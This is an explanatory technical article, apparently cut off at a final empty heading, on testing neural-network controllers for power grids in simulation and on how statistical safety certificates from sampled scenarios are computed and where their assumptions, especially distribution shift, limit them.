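# Stress-testing AI controllers in power systems and the limits of safety certificates based on sampled scenarios

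## Learned controllers in power grids and how they are tested

A power grid carries electricity from generators to consumers over lines, cables and transformers, each of which tolerates only a certain range of operating conditions. Keeping the grid within those ranges takes constant adjustment, as generators raise and lower their output, operators switch lines in and out, and devices along the network correct the voltage. A controller is the rule that turns measurements of the grid into such adjustments. Engineers have traditionally written these rules by hand or computed the actions with an optimisation program. A learned controller is usually a neural network, often trained by reinforcement learning, in which the program tries actions in a simulator and learns to favour those that earn a higher numerical reward.

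Learned controllers are attractive because they are fast. Wind and solar output changes quickly, and a large grid offers more possible actions than people or conventional solvers can search in the minutes available. But because the neural network's control rule is learned rather than written by a person, nobody can tell by inspecting it what the controller will do on an unusual day. Evidence of safety therefore comes mostly from tests in which developers run the controller in simulation under many different conditions and count the failures. These counts can support a statistical certificate, which states with a given confidence that the probability of failure is at most a certain value under conditions like those sampled for the test.

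### What a grid has to keep within limits

Generation and consumption have to match at every moment because power lines store almost no energy. The frequency of an alternating-current grid, nominally 50 hertz in Europe and 60 in North America, shows whether they match. If generation falls short, the spinning generators slow down and the frequency drops; a surplus has the opposite effect. The inertia of heavy machines slows the change, which leaves more time to correct it. If the frequency falls too far, automatic relays cut off blocks of customers to restore the balance. Generators may also disconnect to prevent damage, which deepens the shortage.

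Voltage varies from place to place, and engineers express it "per unit", as a fraction of its nominal value. A typical permitted range is 0.95 to 1.05 per unit, which on a 230-volt supply means 218.5 to 241.5 volts. High voltage stresses insulation and makes equipment disconnect, while low voltage can stall motors and, in the worst case, keep falling until it collapses. The main tool for correcting voltage is reactive power, the part of the alternating power flow that moves back and forth without delivering net energy. Injecting it at a point raises the voltage there, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. *Special Report for SC C2 Power System Operation and Control* (de Oliveira, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026), a survey of papers for the engineers' association CIGRE, summarises a scheme for coordinating reactive power that addresses shortcomings seen in the recent Spanish and Chilean blackouts.

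Lines and transformers also have thermal limits. Current heats a conductor, and a hot line sags and can suffer permanent damage. The loading ratio, usually written ρ, is the flow on a line divided by its limit, so ρ above 1 means an overload. Protection equipment disconnects ("trips") a line that stays overloaded, and the line's flow shifts at once to other lines, which may then overload. *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (Dogoulis and Cordy, 2026) describes this sequence as a route to cascading failure.

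Any component of a power grid can fail without warning, so operators must keep the grid within its limits even after the loss of any single component. This requirement is called N-1 security. Two parallel lines that can each carry 100 megawatts could together carry 200, but under N-1 they may carry only 100 in total, because if one fails, the other has to take the whole flow.

Inverters, which convert the direct current of solar panels or batteries into alternating current, complicate grid control but also give controllers something to act on. Software controls an inverter's output and can change it in a fraction of a second. But inverters have no spinning mass, so the grid loses inertia as they replace conventional power stations.

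### Three control tasks

The common problem on a distribution feeder, the line that runs from a substation out along the streets, is voltage. At midday, rooftop solar panels push power back toward the substation, which raises the voltage at the far end, and in the evening that voltage sags. The controller receives voltages, consumption and solar output along the feeder, or only what one inverter measures at its own terminals, and sets reactive-power set-points for the inverters.

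The voltage at the far end of the line exceeds the voltage at the substation by roughly R·P + X·Q, where P and Q are the active and reactive power injected at the far end, and R and X are the line's resistance and reactance, all in per unit. Suppose R is 0.04, X is 0.03 and the substation voltage is 1.02. Exporting P = 1 then raises the far-end voltage to 1.06, above the limit. If the inverters absorb reactive power, so that Q = −0.5, the voltage falls to 1.045. But P² + Q² cannot exceed S², where S is the inverter's capacity. Absorbing 0.5 while exporting 1 requires an S of about 1.12, so an inverter with S = 1 that exports P = 1 in the sunniest hour of the day has no capacity left for voltage control.

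The typical emergency on a transmission grid is an overloaded line. In *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark designed with European grid operators, the task is to operate a grid for a month in five-minute steps. The controller receives the output of every generator, every load, and the loading and status of every line. It can respond with redispatch, which changes how much the power stations produce, and curtailment, which lowers wind or solar output. These actions take one continuous number per generator, cost money, and are limited by how fast generators can change output. The controller can instead change the topology by switching a line off or on, or by moving a component from one busbar (a connection point inside a substation) to another.

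Switching costs almost nothing, but the number of possible rearrangements grows rapidly with the number of connected elements. A substation with four lines, two generators and one load has 2⁶ − 2³ − 1 = 55, and single substations on the larger test grids have over 65,000. Switching still attracts interest because balancing a grid is expensive. NESO's *Network Topology Optimisation*, a study by Great Britain's system operator, puts the cost of balancing the British transmission system at £2,506 million in 2023/24.

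Battery and building management happens on the customer's side. The controller uses the time, the electricity price, the weather, current consumption and the battery's charge to set how much the battery charges or discharges, or how far to shift heating and cooling. The goal is usually to lower the bill or reduce peak demand while staying within the battery's limits and keeping occupants comfortable. One building can hardly endanger a grid, but a thousand batteries that start charging in the same minute because they respond to the same price can overload the local transformer.

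### Public test environments

Most research on the transmission task runs on Grid2Op, an open-source simulation framework from RTE, the French transmission operator. Grid2Op solves the alternating-current power flow at each step and enforces operating rules, such as a waiting time before a disconnected line may return to service. Its load and generation series are realistic but synthetic. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) reports that RTE used Grid2Op as the base for "Learning to Run a Power Network", a series of competitions held annually between 2019 and 2023. The first competition used the IEEE 14-bus system, a standard test grid with 14 substations and 20 lines. The 2022 winner used a method based on AlphaZero, a board-game program that looks ahead through a tree of possible moves. Entries that used expert systems or brute-force search, without reinforcement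 learning, also took several top-three places.

In a common design from the first competition, the neural network acts only when the loading on some line passes a threshold. Otherwise, the controller does nothing or follows a simple rule. A test in which lines rarely pass the threshold therefore mostly exercises the hand-written part of the controller and provides almost no information about the neural network.

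RL2Grid standardises this kind of work with seven base grids of 14 to 118 substations, 39 tasks, and variants with explicit safety constraints. Some of its grids include an "opponent" that disconnects lines at random. Marchesini and colleagues gave common algorithms up to 48 hours of computing and measured survival, the share of the month that passed before the grid collapsed. On the 14-bus grid, the PPO algorithm reached 74%, or 99% with a rule that takes no action while every line is below 95% of its limit. On the larger grids, no reported method passed 30%, even with the smallest set of actions.

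On the customer side, CityLearn is an environment for demand response and urban energy management in which controllers schedule energy storage across a group of buildings.

### How a closed-loop test runs

The tester starts with a scenario, which is one complete set of outside conditions for a run: load, renewable output, device parameters and outages over time. The simulator computes the flows and voltages for the first moment and passes an observation to the controller, which returns an action. The simulator applies the action, moves to the next moment and solves the power flow again. According to Dogoulis and Cordy, each step in Grid2Op returns a new observation, a reward and a flag that marks the end of the run, when the scenario finishes or the grid blacks out. The record of all steps is called the trajectory.

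The loop is "closed" because the controller's action at 9:00, for example, changes the grid it faces at 9:05. Offline tests, which are easier to run, miss this feedback because they only compare the controller's outputs with a file of known good decisions. In the preprint review *Safety Assurance of AI-Enabled Power Cyber-Physical Systems*, Xie finds that studies still rely heavily on offline accuracy and on a limited range of simulated scenarios, and argues for closed-loop validation before deployment.

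The tester computes a safety score from the trajectory. The score is positive if a limit was violated and negative if all limits held with margin. For line loading, Dogoulis and Cordy measure the risk at any instant by the highest loading ratio on the grid, and the tester can take the highest value over the whole run and subtract 1. A score of 0.08 then means that some line reached 108% of its limit, and −0.15 means that no line went above 85%. Voltage can be scored in the same way, by dividing the distance outside the permitted band by the band's half-width. If the band extends 0.05 either side of nominal, a reading of 1.06 lies 0.01 outside it and scores 0.2. The score for the run is the largest of these numbers. The tester chooses how to scale voltage against loading. This choice does not change the sign of the score, so it does not affect which runs count as failures, but it can change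 which of two failures looks worse.

A safety score is a stricter measure than survival. In RL2Grid, a line may exceed its limit for two steps (ten minutes in total) before the simulator disconnects it. If a controller causes such an overload and clears it before the disconnection, its survival is unaffected, but its safety score is positive because it violated a limit.

The simulator's physics also limits what a test can find. Many tools use the "DC" power flow, a linear approximation that is much faster than the full calculation. NESO puts its typical error at 1 to 2%, with a worst case of about 25%, and warns that such methods misjudge stressed conditions because they assume voltages close to nominal. A test on that model cannot reveal a voltage violation. An ordinary run also does not establish N-1 security, because it includes only the outages in its scenario. A proper N-1 check removes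 each component in turn, at every step. Marchesini and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their benchmark and recommend replacing random disconnections with exhaustive outages or adversarial ones tailored to the controller.

### Why a good average says little about rare failures

Developers train and rank controllers by average reward, and the reward combines quantities that a safety engineer would keep separate. The RL2Grid reward is a weighted sum of three terms, for survival, line margins and cost. The margin term adds up the spare capacity of all lines, counting an overload as negative. A plain sum of margins can therefore be higher for a state with an overload than for one without. If 19 lines run at 50% of their limits and the twentieth at 110%, the relative margins add up to 9.4, but if all twenty run at 60%, they add up to only 8.

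Training with explicit penalties does not guarantee that a controller will stay within safety limits either. Marchesini and colleagues trained a controller under safety constraints on the 14-bus grid, and it violated the overload limits more severely than the unconstrained versions did.

Survival averages have a similar weakness, because they don't show how many scenarios ended in a collapse. Zetto and colleagues report that their best controller survives 7,937 of 8,064 steps on average, or 98.43%, and describe the 14-bus benchmark as effectively solved. The average shortfall is 127 steps, a little over ten hours in a four-week scenario. This average could result from every scenario ending ten hours early, or from a few collapsing in the first days while the rest finish. They also report a standard deviation of 515 steps across scenarios, which makes it possible to estimate the minimum share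 that collapsed. For any quantity that is never negative, the share of cases above zero is at least mean² / (mean² + standard deviation²), which here is 127² / (127² + 515²), or 5.7%. This implies that at least one scenario in eighteen ended in a collapse, though the figure is approximate because both inputs are averages over four training runs.

The average survival of 98.43% makes it hard to see that the controller loses the grid in one month out of eighteen. This failure rate does not carry over to a real grid, because the benchmark is harsh (a controller that never acts survives only 10.5% of the time). Rarer failures barely change the average, since one immediate collapse in a thousand scenarios lowers it by a tenth of a percentage point.

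### How far learned controllers are in use

An advisory tool suggests an action and a person decides whether to carry it out, while in closed-loop control the action goes straight to the equipment. The simulated tests above are of closed-loop control, so they include no person who might catch a bad action or approve one under time pressure. Operators' documents from 2025 and 2026 mostly describe advisory tools.

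NESO's 2025 survey found topology-optimisation software live at 13 transmission operators, but confined to test environments or limited control-room support. Little of this software is learned, though a handful of operators were in the early stages of adopting machine learning. NESO expects human involvement to remain the norm. The survey mentions one product with automated execution for 95% of switching actions, but does not identify it as a learned controller. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the operator of most of the Texas grid, likewise presents machine learning in real-time operation as a source of insights and recommendations for operators.

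The clearest case of a learned tool in regular service is a system at the Japanese grid company Chubu, in operation since 16 May 2023 and described by Fukuzawa (2026) in *Utilization of artificial intelligence for voltage and reactive power control*. Engineers used a year of historical grid data to compute the best settings for generator voltages, transformer taps and reactive-power devices, then trained models to reproduce those settings from live measurements. According to de Oliveira and colleagues, the system kept voltages within their target ranges with far fewer switching operations. They describe its output as recommended settings, and Fukuzawa writes of operators working with the assistance of AI, so it is an advisory tool.

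*On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* describes a 2020 prototype in the control centre of Jiangsu Electric Power Company in China. The prototype exchanged data with the centre's energy management system every five minutes and produced an action in under 20 milliseconds. The evidence for its effectiveness came from numerical studies on snapshots of the real grid. *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems*, a 2024 study by Shi, Zhang and colleagues with engineers from the operator ISO New England, still called real-world use of such voltage control underexplored. According to interviews with European transmission operators summarised by de Oliveira and colleagues, one reason for the slow progress is that many promising academic tools for topology control fail in practice because they ignore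 N-1 security, voltage limits, the feasibility of switching or coordination with neighbouring grids.

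## How a safety certificate is computed from sampled scenarios

A controller that passes every run of a simulated test may still fail on a day that the tester did not sample. The more runs it passes without a failure, the rarer such days are likely to be, and a statistical certificate quantifies this relationship.

Suppose a tester simulates 1,000 sampled days of a learned voltage controller on a distribution feeder with solar inverters. A day counts as a failure if any voltage leaves the band from 0.95 to 1.05 per unit. If no day fails, the usual calculation gives an upper bound of about 0.30% on the daily failure probability, with 95% confidence.

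### From a failure count to a bound

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) describes the calculation for a buyer who can send observations to an outside vendor's controller and receive its actions, but cannot inspect its internals. The method needs only this access, so it works for a neural network of any size.

The tester first freezes the controller, meaning both the network's weights and any hand-written rules around it, such as the loading level at which the network takes over. The tester then draws N scenarios independently from the calibration distribution, the probability distribution chosen to represent operating conditions. On the feeder, each scenario covers one day. GS and colleagues reset the simulator to a fresh random state before every run. Otherwise, a battery that ended one simulated day empty would start the next one empty, and the two results would not be independent.

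After each run, the tester computes the safety score and labels the run a failure if the score is positive. GS and colleagues also count a run as a failure if the controller did not complete its task. Otherwise, a controller could look safe because its runs end early. For example, a grid that blacks out at 10:00 has no overloaded lines in the afternoon.

The result is a count of k failures in N runs. If p is the unknown failure probability, the chance of seeing k failures or fewer is a sum of binomial terms:

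P(at most k failures) = Σ C(N, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, for i from 0 to k

The chance of seeing k or fewer failures in N sampled scenarios shrinks as the true failure probability p grows. The Clopper-Pearson upper bound is the value of p at which this chance has fallen to δ, which the tester picks in advance. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05, so if p were above the bound, k or fewer failures would occur less than one time in twenty. Statistical software can compute the bound directly as the 1 − δ quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and N − k.

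With no failures, only one term of the sum remains. A controller with failure probability p gets through N independent runs cleanly with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this equal to δ and solving for p gives

bound = 1 − δ^(1/N)

For the feeder, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) = 0.00299, or about 0.30%. With no failures, the bound at 95% confidence is approximately 3/N. One failure in the 1,000 days would have raised the bound to 0.47%, five failures to 1.05% and ten to 1.69%.

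The same formula gives the number of runs a tester has to plan for. At 95% confidence, a bound of 1% takes 299 clean runs and a bound of 0.1% takes 2,995. Each further tenfold reduction in the bound takes about ten times as many runs. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) cites thresholds of 10⁻⁴ per item for robots that handle objects and 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for aircraft. If one run covers one item or one hour, meeting these thresholds would take about 30,000 and 3 billion clean runs, respectively. At one second per run, 3 billion runs take 95 years on a single computer.

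Simpler formulas exist, but they work poorly when failures are rare. The common error bar based on the normal curve has zero width when k is 0, so using it would amount to certifying that the controller never fails. Hoeffding's inequality, which GS and colleagues use for average reward, is valid for any bounded quantity but gives a much looser bound here. It adds a margin of √(ln(1/δ)/2N) to the observed failure rate, so with no failures observed on the feeder, the bound would be 3.9%, thirteen times the Clopper-Pearson figure.

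### What the 95% refers to

A certificate contains two probabilities. The 0.30% is an upper bound on the controller's failure rate. The 95% is the confidence level, which accounts for the chance that the 1,000 sampled days include unusually few difficult ones. Whoever accepts the controller must also choose a maximum tolerable failure rate, and GS and colleagues certify a controller only if the upper bound does not exceed this rate.

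The 95% means that a controller that fails on more than 1% of days has less than a 5% chance of being certified. It is not the probability that a given certificate is true. Suppose vendors submit 1,000 controllers that all fail on slightly more than 1% of days, and the tester certifies those that complete 299 days without a violation. Just under 50 will pass, and all of their certificates will be false. The guarantee still holds, because fewer than 5% of the controllers were wrongly certified.

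*Certified Safety Curation* (2026) measured both error rates on benchmark tasks in offline reinforcement learning, where a controller learns from recorded data. The share of all draws that ended in a false certificate stayed below δ on every task. The share of issued certificates that were false ranged from 7% to nearly 100%, with the values near 100% on tasks where fewer than 5% of draws earned a certificate. To judge a certificate, a reader therefore needs to know how many candidates the tester tried and how many passed.

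The same problem arises when a developer tests ten versions of the feeder controller and reports the best. Each test has up to a 5% chance of passing a version that is not good enough, and over ten tests the chance of at least one such error can reach 40%. *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (Wu, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) objects for this reason to an earlier method that reuses one error allowance across several inferences, and recommends dividing the allowance instead. Dividing the 5% equally among ten versions gives δ = 0.005 for each, and a clean record of 1,000 days then gives a bound of 0.53% rather than 0.30%.

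Changing the rules partway through a test has a similar effect. A tester may plan 299 runs for a 1% bound, see one failure, and extend the test to 473 runs, the number at which a single failure still supports that bound. A controller that fails on exactly 1% of days then has two chances to pass, and its total probability of passing is 7.6% rather than the intended 5%. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI agents tested for dangerous capabilities, makes the general point that if testers choose the run counts or the acceptance rule after seeing results, the combined procedure needs its own calibration.

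The bound for the feeder is a failure rate per day, so a bound of 0.30% allows for about 1.1 failing days a year. To support a target of one failing day in ten years, the tester would need almost 11,000 clean days.

Estimating risk over a long period from single runs can take more than multiplication. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues consider an agent that must pass four stages in order and has failed ten out of ten attempts at each. Under their assumptions, this record supports the claim that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing all four stages within 169 attempts if every failure sends it back to the start, but only within 10 attempts if it keeps its progress. A feeder also carries some of its state from one day to the next, for instance in the charge of its batteries, so a test that resets every day leaves out whatever builds up over a difficult week.

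### Split conformal prediction

Counting failures ignores how close each run came to breaking a limit, so a day when the voltage peaked at 1.0499 counts the same as one when it peaked at 1.02. In *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) instead keep the worst margin from each run, on the grounds that a run with a large margin is much less likely to break a limit under noise or other perturbations.

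Split conformal prediction uses these margins. It takes the safety scores of the sampled days and produces a threshold that a new day's score will exceed with probability at most ε. "Split" means the developer trains on one part of the data and the tester sets the threshold on another, the calibration sample.

To find the threshold, the tester sorts the N scores from lowest to highest and takes the one at position (1 − ε)(N + 1), rounded up. A value picked by its position in a sorted list is called an order statistic. For 1,000 days and ε = 1%, the position is 991, so the threshold is the tenth-highest score. A score of 1 corresponds to half the width of the voltage band, or 0.05 per unit, so if the threshold is −0.12, every voltage on a new day will stay at least 0.006 per unit inside the limits with a probability of at least 99%.

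The proof assumes only that the 1,000 sampled days and the new day are exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability distribution does not depend on the order in which they are listed. The distribution can have any shape. Ignoring ties, the new day's score is therefore equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top ten, which happens with probability 10/1,001, just under 1%.

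Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Days picked at random without replacement from an archive are also exchangeable, although they are not independent. Consecutive calendar days are generally not exchangeable, because hot days come in runs and solar capacity on the feeder grows from year to year.

The 99% in this result is an average over all possible calibration samples, called marginal coverage. The tester has only one sample, and if it is milder than usual, the threshold will be too low. The probability that applies to the tester's own threshold is the coverage conditional on that sample. *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos, 2025) shows that, for independent draws, if r of the N calibration scores lie above the threshold, the probability that a new score exceeds it follows a Beta distribution with parameters r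 + 1 and N − r.

For the tenth-highest of 1,000 scores, r is 9. The exceedance probability averages 1.0% across samples, but it is above 1.57% in one sample out of twenty. A tester who wants 95% confidence that the probability is below 1% for their own sample has to use the fifth-highest score, for which the 95% upper bound is 0.91%.

The two kinds of coverage differ most, in relative terms, at the highest score. In the feeder example, even that score is negative. Under marginal coverage, the probability that the next day exceeds it is 1/1,001, or 0.10%. Conditional coverage at 95% confidence gives 0.30%, which equals the Clopper-Pearson bound for zero failures. Two reports on the same 1,000 runs could therefore both be correct while quoting figures that differ by a factor of three.

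### The scenario approach

Engineers sometimes use the sampled scenarios for design. Suppose the feeder has ten inverters and needs a fallback for the midday hours in case the neural network goes offline. The fallback is a fixed amount of reactive power for each inverter to absorb. The engineer chooses the ten amounts to minimize their total while keeping every voltage within the band in all 1,000 sampled middays.

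The scenario approach applies if the problem is convex, meaning roughly that any blend of two acceptable solutions is also acceptable. The fallback meets this condition under the linear voltage approximation, because each voltage then changes in proportion to the reactive power. In the general form, the engineer minimises an objective function over d decision variables x, subject to a constraint g(x, ω) ≤ 0 for every sampled scenario ω. The violation probability V is the chance that a new scenario breaks the constraint for the chosen x.

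If the problem has a unique solution, then with confidence at least 1 − δ the violation probability is no more than the ε that solves

Σ C(N, i) · εⁱ · (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ = δ, for i from 0 to d − 1

For ten decision variables and 1,000 scenarios, ε is 1.57%. The average of V over all possible samples is at most d/(N + 1), or 1.0%. Wu and colleagues quote a simpler sufficient condition, ε ≥ (2/N)(ln(1/δ) + d), which gives a looser bound of 2.6%.

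The number of variables matters because the solution is fitted to the sample. In a convex problem with d variables, at most d scenarios determine the optimum, and removing any of the others leaves it unchanged. Those other scenarios act somewhat like an independent test. With more variables, the solution can fit more of the sample's peculiarities, so success on the sample is weaker evidence of success on new days.

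The scenario approach can't be used on the neural network itself, because the network's training is not convex and, with more weights than scenarios, the formula gives no useful bound. The tester instead has to freeze the trained network and count its failures on fresh scenarios.

Wu and colleagues use the approach for a smaller object, a barrier certificate, which is a function of the system's state whose value separates safe states from unsafe ones. Control engineers often call this function a "safety certificate" too, so it can be confused with the statistical kind. When the function is a neural network, approximation errors remove its guarantee. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) describes a remedy that again uses sampled trajectories and the same two numbers, one for the violation rate and one for the chance of an unrepresentative sample.

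### How the three methods are related

O'Sullivan and colleagues prove that a conformal threshold solves a scenario problem with one decision variable. The problem is to find the smallest number that is at least as large as every score left after discarding the r highest. They also use conformal prediction to derive the scenario approach's average of d/(N + 1), taking the value of the constraint g as the score and assuming that exactly d scenarios determine the solution.

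Nine failures in 1,000 runs, a threshold set at the tenth-highest score, and a design with ten decision variables all lead to the same binomial sum and the same figure of 1.57% at 95% confidence. The figure supports a different claim in each case.

| Method | Fixed before the draw | Computed from the sample | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure count with Clopper-Pearson bound | Controller and safety limits | Number of failures | The controller's failure rate is at most the bound |
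| Split conformal prediction | Controller and the permitted exceedance probability | Threshold on the safety score | A new day's score will rarely exceed the threshold |
| Scenario approach | Constraints and number of decision variables | The decision itself | The decision will rarely break its constraints in a new scenario |

The conditions in the second column are easy to violate by accident. O'Sullivan and colleagues criticise an earlier analysis for choosing the number of discarded scores after seeing the sample, although its bound requires that number to be fixed in advance. The failure count is the most direct way to judge whether a finished controller is safe enough to connect. The conformal threshold also shows how much margin is left on all but the worst days.

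### Who decides what is safe enough

None of these calculations can settle which failure rate is acceptable. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, make that choice a separate stage of certification. In Stage One, a competent authority publicly fixes the acceptable failure probability and the domain of inputs over which it must hold. In Stage Two, the developer computes an upper bound on the system's failure rate, and the system passes only if the bound does not exceed the authority's figure. (Levy and Perl write δ for the acceptable failure probability, not for the chance of a misleading sample.)

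In the feeder example, an authority that tolerated failures on 0.5% of days could accept the controller based on its 1,000 clean runs. If the authority tolerated failures on only 0.1% of days, those runs would not be enough, and the tester would have had to plan for 2,995.

For Stage Two, Levy and Perl use two existing tools for neural networks that sort inputs into categories, instead of the Clopper-Pearson bound. The first, RoMA, perturbs one input at random many times and records the network's highest confidence in a wrong answer each time. If these values follow a normal distribution, possibly after a mathematical transformation, the fitted curve gives the probability that a perturbation causes an error. The second, gRoMA, averages the results over many inputs and adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality.

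The fitted curve extrapolates beyond the worst value observed, so it can yield very small probabilities from modest samples. This requires an assumption that a plain failure count does not need. When the values fail the test for normality, Levy and Perl fall back on narrowing the certified domain or exhaustively checking a bounded set of inputs.

The evidence for RoMA's accuracy comes from collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons, which are small enough for an exact calculation. RoMA's estimates came within 1% of the exact values in under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. That precision is useful for failure rates of several per cent but too coarse to confirm a rate of one in a billion.

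In the worked case, an emergency braking system for cars, the target is nevertheless one in a billion per operating hour. The case is a proof of concept and contains no measured results. A Hoeffding margin of 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence would require about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ sampled images. Under the zero-failure formula, it would take 4.6 billion clean runs, far fewer but still too many for most simulators.

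Levy and Perl limit the certificate to random failures within the stated domain. It does not cover hostile attacks, inputs from outside the domain, explainability or fairness. Any material update to the system, or any change in where it operates, requires a new certificate. Separating the two stages is useful for grids, whatever one thinks of the tools, because it prevents a developer from choosing the acceptable failure rate after seeing the test result.

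### The assumptions behind the number

The feeder's bound of 0.30% per day depends on five assumptions:

1. The draws are independent. Suppose the 1,000 days combine 50 weather recordings with 20 load profiles each, and the weather alone decides whether a day fails. The test then contains only 50 independent results, and the bound rises to 5.8%. Casablanca, Schön and colleagues (2025), in *LUCID*, assume independent data for their own verification tool and point to methods for dependent data, some of which treat the sample as effectively smaller.

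2. The controller is fixed. The version in operation has to be the version in the test, with the same weights, thresholds and surrounding rules. The developer must not have trained or tuned it on the test scenarios, and it must not keep learning after the test.

3. The simulator is accurate. He and colleagues warn that simulated tests can understate risk because the simulator differs from the real system. Cleaveland and colleagues show how a limit on the difference between simulated and real trajectories can carry a risk estimate from one to the other. If feeder voltages in simulation and reality never differ by more than 0.005 per unit, for example, the tester can count a day as clean only when the simulated voltages stay between 0.955 and 1.045. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) derives such a limit from samples, but the limit has its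 own chance of being wrong, which the tester has to add to δ.

4. The failure label is correct. A simulation that checks voltages every five minutes misses an excursion that lasts thirty seconds, and a score based on three measuring points misses a violation at a fourth. If the label catches only half of the failing days, the true bound is 0.60%.

5. The distribution stays the same later. The days that the controller meets in operation have to come from the calibration distribution. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the corresponding step in their own setting the transport assumption and state plainly that the audit does not test it. Adding more simulated days from the same distribution tightens the bound but gives no information about whether that distribution matches operation.

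## Why a valid certificate may not describe operation

The bound of 0.30% for the feeder controller applies only to days from the calibration distribution. The bound can still be true if the controller fails once a week in operation, because operating days on the feeder could follow a different distribution. A tester who drew another 1,000 days from the calibration distribution would probably see few failures or none.

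### One rare type of day

Suppose 1% of days in the calibration distribution combine a clear sky with low load. On those days, solar exports push the voltage up, and the controller fails 30% of the time. It never fails on other days. Its overall failure rate is 0.01 × 0.30 = 0.3%, in line with the certificate.

If clear days with low load become 20% of all days, the failure rate rises to 0.20 × 0.30 = 6%, or 22 failing days a year instead of one. The controller still performs as well on each type of day as it did in the test, but the mix of days has changed. An unusually sunny year could change the mix. So could the closure of a factory on the feeder, because without a large daytime customer every clear day has low load.

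With several types of day, the failure rate is

Σ wᵢ · fᵢ

where wᵢ is the share of days that belong to type i and fᵢ is the controller's failure rate on them. The certificate bounds this sum for the calibration shares only. No single term can exceed the sum, so a bound of 0.30% implies that fᵢ is at most 0.30% / wᵢ. On a type that makes up 10% of the sampled days, the controller can fail at most 3% of the time. On a type that makes up 1%, the limit is 30%. If the share is below 0.3%, the controller could fail on every such day without contradicting the certificate.

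Checking the rare days separately helps only if the sample contains enough of them. A sample of 1,000 days contains about ten clear days with low load. If the controller passes all ten, the Clopper-Pearson upper bound on its failure rate on such days is still 26%. Lowering that bound to 1% takes 299 such days without a failure, which means either sampling them deliberately or drawing about 30,000 days at random.

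A shift can also make the controller safer, for instance if cloudy weather removes the difficult days. The certificate doesn't show whether a shift raises or lowers the risk, or by how much, although a tester who states a maximum size for the shift can bound the increase. Conformal thresholds have the same weakness, which researchers have measured for fixed thresholds in N-1 screening.

If only the shares of each type of day change, and the tester knows the new shares, the tester can recompute the sum from the old test results. This doesn't work if operation includes types of day missing from the sample, or if the same outside conditions start to produce different failures.

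### Load and weather that the sampled scenarios miss

Distribution shift can affect several parts of a closed loop. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes changes in the starting state, the system's response to actions, the reward, the observations and the implementation of the controller. On the feeder, batteries could start the day empty, an inverter could react more slowly than its model, a voltage meter could drift, or the developer could compress the neural network after the test to fit a smaller processor. A changed reward does not affect the failure rate of a controller that has stopped learning.

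Load is a common source of shift because testers often have to invent the load patterns they use. Papadopoulos, Tsaousoglou and Vorwerk (2026), in *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning for Secure and Stable Power System Operation*, trained a controller on a test grid with nine buses and three loads. The controller switches lines and adjusts generators to make oscillations die out faster and to prevent overloads, including those that would follow the loss of any one line. In each 20-step scenario, every load follows a random walk. Most changes are small, with a standard deviation of 2% of the load's nominal value, but once per scenario a load may jump up or down by about half. The researchers chose these numbers empirically because they had no representative records of how real loads deviate.

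Of the 60,000 scenarios generated, 500 were set aside for evaluation. A controller that passed all 500 would have a failure rate of at most 0.60% at 95% confidence, but only on scenarios drawn from the random walk that generated them. In that random walk, each load has an 83% chance of a large jump within the 20 steps. Frequent jumps make sense for training because the controller needs practice with sudden changes. But the random walk has no known relation to any real grid, so a failure rate calibrated on it could be too high or too low for actual operation.

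The three loads also move independently. Under the rules of the random walk, all three jump downward at the same step in about 0.2% of scenarios. If a common cause, such as a storm, moved them together, this would happen in 42% of scenarios. Each load taken alone would behave identically in both cases, so comparing individual loads with real measurements would not reveal the missing correlation. The joint drop is harder for the grid to handle because the loads no longer offset one another.

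Chertkov (2026), in *How suboptimal is my stochastic network controller allowed to be?*, expects abrupt, correlated changes in demand from data centres that train and run AI models. He computes another kind of certificate, an upper limit on how far a controller's cost exceeds the best achievable cost. For a simple generator controller on the IEEE 118-bus grid after a severe loss of load, the limit was 2.8% under uniform random disturbances and 39% when the disturbances varied in strength across the grid. These figures concern cost rather than safety, and a large limit may partly reflect a loose calculation. They still show how much a certified number can depend on the assumed fluctuations.

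Real records avoid the problem of invented load, but they can become outdated. In the earlier feeder example, the far-end voltage exceeded the substation voltage of 1.02 per unit by 0.04 times the exported power. If the highest export in the archive is 0.6, the voltage without any control peaks at 1.044, below the limit of 1.05. If residents then add a quarter more solar capacity and the export grows to 0.75, the voltage reaches the limit, so a day that needed no action from the controller in the test now leaves no margin.

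Greater variability can expose weaknesses that a routine test misses. *Data-Assimilation-Assisted Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Control under Load Uncertainty* (2026) took controllers already trained with the PPO algorithm and tested them with three kinds of load information: the true loads, uncorrected model estimates, and estimates corrected by a filter. At the load variability used in training, survival was close to its maximum, so it hardly distinguished the three cases. Under greater variability, and without retraining, the controllers with corrected estimates stayed close to their performance with the true loads. With uncorrected estimates, they collapsed early more often and had line warnings in a larger share of steps. A certificate based on survival in the first test would not have shown how much the controllers depended on accurate load information.

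### Measured changes in PowerZooJax

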